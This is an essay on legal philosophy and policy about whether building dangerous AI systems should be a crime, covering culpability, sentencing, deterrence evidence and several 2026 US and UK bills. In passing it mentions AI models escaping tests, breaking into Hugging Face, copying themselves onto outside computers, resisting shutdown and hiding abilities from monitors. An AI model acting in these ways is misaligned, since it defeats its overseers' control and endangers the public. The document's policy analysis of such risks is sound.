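Defenders of early punishment can reply that even an unlikely disaster can justify punishment if it would be bad enough. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) gives one technical sense of risk as statistical expected value, which for a single possible disaster is the harm multiplied by its probability.

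Suppose that losing control of a particular system would kill 100 million people. Suppose also that the project would be expected to save 1,000 lives by speeding up medical research. The result depends on the assumed chance of disaster:

| Chance of disaster | Expected deaths | Compared with the 1,000 lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 times as many |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 times as many |
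| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | The same |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | One hundredth as many |

If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the project would almost certainly kill nobody, yet the expected deaths are ten times the expected lives saved. This is a good argument against making the state wait until catastrophe is probable. But a pessimist who accepts the probability in the first row and a sceptic who accepts the one in the last will reach opposite conclusions by the same method, and no experiment has shown which of them is right. The benefits are uncertain too. If the project would save a million lives, the expected deaths would equal the expected lives saved at a chance of 1 in 100.

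The method could also justify banning ordinary research on a wild guess about probability, if the imagined harm is large enough. Mill feared this kind of abuse. A legislature could guard against it by requiring evidence about the system, such as its test results or a record of earlier versions escaping. Such evidence has existed for break-ins since the summer of 2026, but not for a catastrophe.

Husak makes the more fundamental objection that the state may not punish people beyond what they deserve, even to achieve some greater good. Expected harm may justify closing a laboratory, which is not necessarily a punishment, but prison requires personal blame. Someone who defends punishment here can answer that a person who knowingly exposes millions of strangers to a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, without a good reason, does deserve it. Whether that answer applies to a developer depends on what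 she knew and why she went ahead.

### Punishing people who endanger nobody

A driver who has tested her reactions may know that she can drive safely after drinking slightly more than the legal limit. If she does so, she commits a crime even though she endangers nobody. Duff and Marshall use a case like hers to separate two ideas that people often treat as one harm principle. Under the first, the state may punish conduct that is itself harmful or dangerous. Under the second, the state may ban conduct if the ban would prevent harm, even though some people who break it are harmless.

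The engineers who leave an AI agent working on a train-times chatbot over the weekend are in the same position as the driver. Their work threatens no one, but a general rule against unsupervised AI research might still prevent a disaster elsewhere.

Duff and Marshall think it can be fair to punish people for building a system that has harmed no one. Drivers, for example, overrate their own skill and disagree about what is safe, so the state needs a clear rule for everyone. If the rule is reasonable, citizens ought to obey it, and breaking it is a public wrong. Duff and Marshall also note that some harms accumulate. A whole town's rubbish might poison a river even though one person's would not. Similarly, thousands of small AI experiments could together show someone how to build a dangerous system.

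Ferzan replies that ignoring a shared rule is different from creating a serious danger. If the rule-breaker's wrong is selfishness, the state should not punish it as though it were the danger the rule was meant to prevent. A company that trains a model without a required licence could fairly be penalised for ignoring the licensing system, but the breach alone would not show that its engineers deserve the same sentence as people who nearly caused a catastrophe.

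The expert driver can complain because she knows she is safe. Nobody can yet show that a superintelligent system is safe, so its developer has little reason to call a strict rule unfair. The chatbot engineers have a much better complaint, and a law that exempted small, isolated projects would address most of it.

*Preventive Justice* (2014), by Ashworth and the criminologist Lucia Zedner, also deals with orders that it is a crime to disobey. UKRI's description of the research project of the same name calls these "two-step" measures and says that they need principled limits. The British draft would similarly let the Home Secretary order a developer to stop. Simester and von Hirsch object to such measures because they think elected legislators should decide what is criminal, in laws that apply to everyone. Under the draft, a minister would in effect create a crime for one company. But the order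 would be temporary and would specify exactly what the developer must stop, which makes it fairer. A right to challenge it quickly in court would make it fairer still.

### How much blame does a developer deserve?

Duff's *Criminalizing Endangerment* distinguishes attacking people from endangering them. An attacker means to harm someone, so the attack fails if the victim escapes. A person who merely endangers others does not want the harm and may be relieved when it does not happen, but shows too little concern for their safety.

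A person who builds an AI system to overthrow a government is preparing an attack. Most AI developers, including those who commit the British offence of *intentional* development, would at worst be endangering people. They intend to build the system, not to kill anyone. The offence of automating AI research requires no fault about harm, so it does poorly on Husak's test of high culpability.

Suppose a chief scientist sincerely believes her system is safe. As Simons explains in *Retributivism Refined*, Alexander and Ferzan would judge her by the risks she believes she is creating and her reasons for creating them. On their view, if she sees no danger, she is not reckless, however foolish her belief. They would not punish even a driver who speeds round a blind bend, confident he can stop in time. A scientist who is confident she can switch off her system is in much the same position.

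Duff is less forgiving, because a person who fails even to notice a danger may show by this that she doesn't care enough about others. His view seems fairer for someone who runs a laboratory and receives its safety reports, since noticing danger is part of her job. It would be harsh on a student who had never heard of the danger.

Many company leaders could not plausibly deny seeing the danger, because they have warned the public about it. Their better defence is that they had a good reason to continue, such as keeping ahead of a more careless rival. Lord Hunt told the Lords that each company feels compelled to move faster because its competitors are doing the same. But if every company can use this excuse, the law restrains none of them. A developer should at least have to show that her project makes a disaster less likely.

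In *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, Paul Robinson argues that a legislature should decide which risks to forbid before asking when a person is to blame for taking one. This approach could make sincere belief less decisive. A licence requirement would make that decision in advance. The scientist's confidence would not excuse her for knowingly training without a licence, though a judge could consider it when sentencing her.

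### Junior engineers, and who has to prove what

Husak asks whether people with minor roles in selling drugs deserve the same liability as the people in charge. The same issue arises in an AI laboratory, where an engineer who maintains the training code may not see the safety results or have the power to cancel the run. She could still be guilty under the British draft, while the American bill seems to focus on decision-makers.

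Supporters of the British approach can reply that no executive could build such a system alone. If everyone who did only a small part of the work were innocent, a company could divide a dangerous project until hardly anyone was guilty. Knowledge and the power to act are also fairer measures of blame than job titles, because some junior staff know more than their managers. An engineer who sees that a model has copied itself onto an outside computer, and deletes the alert so that the project can continue, deserves more blame than an executive whom nobody told.

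The British draft's defence for people who contribute to someone else's offence seems to require them to prove their innocence. Ferzan objects to this kind of shortcut in general because a lower standard of proof would convict more innocent people as well as more guilty ones. An electrician who wired a data centre, for example, could struggle to prove that she had no way of knowing what a company meant to train there.

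A company holds the records of its own tests and decisions, so it seems fair to make it produce some evidence that it took precautions, as long as the prosecutor must still disprove its account. Duff and Marshall accept a comparable presumption that a driver over the alcohol limit is unfit to drive. But they say the driver must be allowed to show that she was fit if the offence is supposed to punish dangerous driving. By the same reasoning, a developer should be able to rebut the British draft's presumption that an improvement in hacking ability creates a substantial risk.

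### Life imprisonment for a risk

Ordinary endangerment offences carry short sentences. Duff and Marshall report that a drunk driver in Germany faces up to five years in prison for putting a particular person in danger, but only one year if the prosecutor cannot show that anyone was at risk. The Model Penal Code treats recklessly putting someone in danger of death as a misdemeanour, with a maximum sentence of one year. A life sentence for endangerment would put a developer who had hurt nobody in the same sentencing range as a murderer.

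Defenders of punishment can answer that luck often determines whether a risk leads to harm. Husak describes theorists who want the law to ignore luck because, in their view, two people who shoot with the same intention are equally to blame even if only one victim dies. British law already allows a life sentence for making a biological weapon that nobody uses. Waiting for harm may also be impractical, because an AI catastrophe might leave no court to try anyone.

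These are good reasons to allow a severe sentence for someone who knowingly runs a system that could kill millions, but not to threaten everyone else with the same sentence. The drivers in the German example endanger only a few people at a time, so their sentences are only a rough guide here. But the defenders' argument about luck applies only if the person intended the harm or knew the risk, and the British offences do not always require either. The risk that a disaster would leave no courts justifies punishing people before it happens, but does not determine how long they should spend in prison.

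Life imprisonment is only the maximum sentence, so a judge could give the chatbot engineers far less. But as Simester and von Hirsch point out, the public also learns from the range of possible sentences how seriously the state regards a crime. The British draft sets the same maximum for leaving agents to shrink a chatbot over the weekend as for building a system that could overpower the police and the army.

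## Would making development a crime prevent dangerous systems?

A criminal ban would probably stop most large companies in the country that passed it, if inspectors could see what the companies were doing. It would have much less effect on foreign laboratories or on a small group with stolen model weights, and it could give developers a reason to hide alarming test results. A narrower crime, disobeying an official order to stop, would avoid some of these problems, and one bill in Congress includes it.

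Nobody has yet enforced a ban on developing superintelligence, so the evidence has to come from other bans. Laws against hacking are the closest comparison.

### What hacking laws have achieved

In *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation*, Hui, Kim and Wang tested whether the Budapest Convention reduced denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers flood a computer with traffic until it stops working. They compared countries that were enforcing the treaty with countries that were not, using records of attacks in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. Enforcement reduced attacks by 11.8% on average, and by up to 68.7% in countries that had made no reservations to the treaty, according to a summary by Hui's university, HKUST (2017).

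There was no such fall in countries that had made reservations about helping foreign police. Attackers apparently cared whether investigators could trace them across borders. The study's appendix quotes a 2008 post on a hackers' forum advising readers never to hack without knowing the laws.

But attacks on countries outside the treaty increased, so some attackers had picked other victims. Governments also chose whether to join, and those that joined may have been improving their defences at the same time. Above all, the study measured how often people used attack tools, so it can't show whether the treaty's rules against *making* them helped.

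Police have had less lasting success against suppliers. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 websites that sold denial-of-service attacks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that within three days one of them was back, at a new address registered six months earlier, and ranked among the million most popular websites. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) reviews almost a decade of takedowns and arrests and finds that they often reduced this trade considerably but briefly, because customers moved to other sites.

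A much cheaper measure worked better in Britain. The National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds showing adverts to people who searched for attack services, warning them that the attacks were illegal. Demand for attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months, while attacks on other countries kept rising. Similar adverts elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

A leading AI company should be easier to deter than the owner of an attack website, because its address and executives are publicly known and it can't move its data centres quickly. Someone running stolen weights on rented computers is more like the website owner.

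### Would a life sentence deter more than a short one?

In a 2013 review of deterrence research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the chance of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. He found little evidence that making long sentences longer prevents much crime. On that evidence, the difference between Britain's proposed life sentence and America's proposed 20 years matters less than whether anyone would discover the offence.

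Most of that research concerns ordinary crime, and executives may respond differently. They plan ahead, take legal advice and have a lot to lose, so even a few months in prison might worry them. But when Sally Simpson and colleagues reviewed studies of corporate crime in 2014, they found that laws and penalties alone had little clear effect. Combining measures, such as inspections and penalties, worked better.

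The chance of punishment also depends on whether prosecutors want to bring cases. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". The attorney general serves under the president, so a company could expect little enforcement of a federal ban under an administration with that view.

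### What could inspectors see?

Inspectors can find a large data centre through chip sales and electricity use. But to learn what it is doing, they need the developer's logs, which record what each group of chips ran and when, and staff who can explain them.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would use such records. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system after a serious incident. The company would have to keep the model weights and the system's operating data, and the department would use audits, operating data or on-site inspections to check that the company had obeyed.

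Checking that one known system is off is much easier than checking that nobody in the country is building a forbidden one. Inspectors might miss research made up of many small experiments, because each could look like ordinary work.

A determined government can hide a large weapons programme. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which the authorities blamed on contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but the treaty gave them no right to inspect the site. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President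 Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

A private company would find it harder to keep such a secret, because it can't control the police or stop its staff from leaving. But the Soviet case shows a serious weakness in an international ban, since a government could run the forbidden project itself.

It also shows the value of insiders. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would protect AI workers who report wrongdoing. A worker whose employer retaliated could get the job back and twice the lost pay. The protection covers reports of what the worker reasonably believes is a violation of federal law on AI, so an engineer who reported a frightening but legal project might not be protected. Making the project a crime would extend the protection to that engineer.

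A ban can also discourage insiders from reporting violations. Under the British superintelligence bill, an engineer who took part in a forbidden project could be guilty, so reporting it might mean confessing to a crime. Under the American ban, mainly decision-makers seem to risk prison, which leaves other staff freer to talk.

### Would the work move abroad?

Germany's law on hacking tools moved at least one project abroad. The German developer of KisMAC, a program for finding and testing wireless networks, gave up the project because of the law in July 2007, shortly before it took effect. Another developer took over, and people could still download the program. Two years later, the Federal Constitutional Court interpreted the law more narrowly.

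A large AI laboratory can't move abroad as easily as a small software project, because it needs thousands of scarce chips, a great deal of electricity and hundreds of specialists willing to emigrate. But it can rent computing power in another country while its staff stay where they are, so a ban would need to cover people in the country who direct forbidden work abroad.

Rival laboratories already abroad are a bigger problem. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, opposed the American ban on the day Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced it. ITIF (2026) argued that China would keep developing AI and gain a strategic advantage, while the risks would remain. It also called the benefits of AI tangible and many of the worst dangers speculative, and wanted safety research to continue alongside the development of more capable systems.

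How strong the China argument is depends on whether anyone could control superintelligence. If a Chinese company could, the United States might be badly harmed by having stopped development. If nobody could, there would be little point in building it first, because an American system would threaten Americans as much as a Chinese one.

Even in the second case, ITIF is right that a ban in one country would not remove the danger from other countries. But the ban could delay it, because foreign laboratories would have fewer American discoveries to copy and less reason to rush. The length of the delay would depend on how far behind those laboratories are.

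Supporters of a ban can reply that export controls would slow Chinese developers by keeping the best chips from them, but some restricted chips still reach China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, helped to provide them. Members of both parties responded by pushing for stricter controls in the annual defence bill. Imperfect controls can still raise costs and cause delays, but they can't guarantee that a rival never builds a dangerous system.

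A treaty would deal with the problem more directly. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American bill's pause. Governments would track advanced chips and move all but very small clusters of them into monitored facilities. The agreement would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes compliance harder to verify.

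This plan is more complete than a national ban because it covers foreign rivals and limits the research that would let developers do more with fewer chips. Inspectors could monitor the chips more easily than the research, which a few people can do on ordinary computers. The plan also requires two governments that compete over AI to open their data centres to scrutiny. The Budapest study gives some support to the idea, since the benefit appeared where countries agreed to cooperate.

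### Would developers hide what they find?

Suppose a company tests its new model and finds that it can copy itself onto other computers. Under a criminal ban, a test report that would otherwise be embarrassing could become evidence against the people who approved the training. The company might therefore run fewer tests, put less in writing, or have its lawyers commission the tests and then claim that the results are confidential legal advice.

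Making development a crime could also hinder safety research. Researchers sometimes train a model to deceive people so they can test ways to detect deception. The British bill lists manipulation as a dangerous skill and has no general exemption for research, so a cautious company might cancel this work, especially since it earns no money.

Security research has had similar problems. In *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, Xiao and Sellars (2025) find that researchers still face legal risks under hacking law, copyright law and websites' terms of service, though researchers now understand those risks better and some of the risks have eased considerably. The harm to research therefore need not be permanent, but researchers have waited decades for clearer rules, and the same delay would be harmful in AI.

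Suppressing dangerous knowledge can also make people less safe. *See No Evil, Hear No Evil?*, by Yue, Wang and Hui, found that when a large hackers' forum discussed denial-of-service attacks 1% more, attacks fell by 0.032% to 0.122%. It estimated that two posts a day could mean 700 to 2,600 fewer victims a day. Posts with similar keywords sometimes had opposite effects, so a censor could not have told the harmful ones from the helpful ones by their subject. Discussing an attack is different from publishing a finished tool, and the finding may not apply to AI, but it is a reason to exempt published research from a ban on development.

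Immunity can make it safer to admit wrongdoing. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has promised not to prosecute the first company to confess to taking part in a price-fixing cartel before an investigation begins, if it cooperates and meets the other conditions. Employees who cooperate are protected too. Applications for immunity rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The policy works partly because each cartel member fears that another will confess first.

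Employees could still report an AI company that works on a forbidden project without partners. If the first *person* to report the project got immunity, executives would have to worry that any engineer might go to the authorities before they did.

The immunity should apply only if the company shuts the model down and keeps the records, and it should not cover a company that built the system on purpose. Otherwise, a company could build a forbidden system, confess and keep it, and the ban would barely restrict the company.

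Compulsory reporting needs similar care. In the United States, individuals can refuse to give evidence that would incriminate them, but companies can't. A law could therefore make a company report a dangerous result while the engineers who understand it refuse to explain it. Prosecutors can overcome that refusal by guaranteeing not to use an engineer's testimony, or anything it leads them to, against that engineer. When a dangerous system may still be running, getting the explanation probably matters more than convicting the engineer.

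### Shutdown orders and fines

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill generally covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and be able to shut the system down. These incidents include a system resisting shutdown, hiding its abilities from monitors, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage that nobody intended.

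ControlAI, which wrote the British ban, also supports this bill, according to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The two positions are consistent because a shutdown order deals with systems that already exist.

The bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the Hugging Face break-in began during a test. One of the models had also not been released. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the environment was no longer controlled once the models got out. But the bill has no such definition for "other structured testing".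 The exclusion sensibly protects researchers who provoke bad behaviour on purpose, but it should end when a system escapes from the test.

Nor could a shutdown order recall weights that a company had already published.

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft relies on disclosure and inspection. Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish a safety plan and follow it. Government-licensed auditors would check compliance twice a year, but developers would not need permission to train a model. Breaking the rules could bring penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, but nobody could go to prison for it. The draft does include prison sentences for people who use AI to commit fraud.

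For three years, the draft would also stop states from regulating the development of AI models, though they could still regulate models after deployment. A state could not ban building superintelligence during that time, even though the draft contains no federal ban.

In July the two sponsors replaced the draft with the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which goes further. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident involving the model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, for example because the model escapes its developer's control. Anyone who wilfully disobeys a suspension order could go to prison for up to ten years.

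| | AI Kill Switch Act | June draft of the Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When can the government stop a system? | After a serious incident | No emergency power | When it presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Does that power cover a model still in development? | Generally not, if the company offers it to nobody | Not applicable | Yes |
| Highest civil penalty for developers | $20 million a day | $1 million per violation per day | $10 million per violation per day |
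| Prison for developers | None | None | Up to 10 years for wilfully disobeying an order |
| Status in early December 2026 | In the House Homeland Security Committee | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee; sponsor planning changes |

On 19 November, Trahan published a new outline of the FRONTIER Act that would let states keep stricter laws, but the full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the session ends on 3 January 2027. Both bills will lapse if they haven't passed by then. Their sponsors could reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control and in which Lieu will be part of the House Democratic leadership.

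### What would a crime add?

The threat of prison affects executives personally because nobody else can serve their sentence, whereas a company's shareholders bear the cost of its fines. A fine of $20 million a day comes to $7.3 billion a year, which would ruin most businesses, but a company that expected to earn far more from superintelligence might treat it as a business cost.

Lawsuits are least effective at deterring the worst disasters. The threat of being sued gives companies a reason to prevent harm they can afford to pay for, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, but the losses from a disaster that killed millions would far exceed a company's assets. The FRONTIER Act would also protect licensed auditors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, with an exception for proven wilful misconduct. Their main reason to be careful would then be the fear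 of losing their licences.

The offence of disobeying an order has the benefit of personal punishment without most of the problems of a general ban. A prosecutor would have to prove only that the defendant wilfully broke the order, not that a model was superintelligent. The order must describe the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. A company that reported a dangerous result would not be confessing to this crime, because the crime occurs only when someone disobeys an order.

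If disobeying an order is a crime, there must be a fair way to challenge the order. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the company can ask for a hearing at which the Commerce Secretary must justify it. The company can't challenge the order in court until it becomes final, except on constitutional grounds. The bill also seems to prevent a defendant from arguing at trial that a final order was invalid. That is harsh for someone facing ten years in prison, and it makes the quality of the earlier review very important.

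An order can stop only a project that the government knows about. To deter secret projects, a legislature would need another offence, such as knowingly starting a very large training run without registering it. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register, but the penalty for not registering would be a fine.

Neither bill would do much about the programmer if she bought stolen weights and ran them at home. The Kill Switch Act would not apply to her because she has no revenue, and she could not pay a large fine anyway. Police would need a warrant to stop her, and to get one they would normally need evidence of a crime. Buying the stolen weights may have been a crime. But if she had downloaded weights that a company published legally, there might be no crime to investigate until she used them to attack someone.
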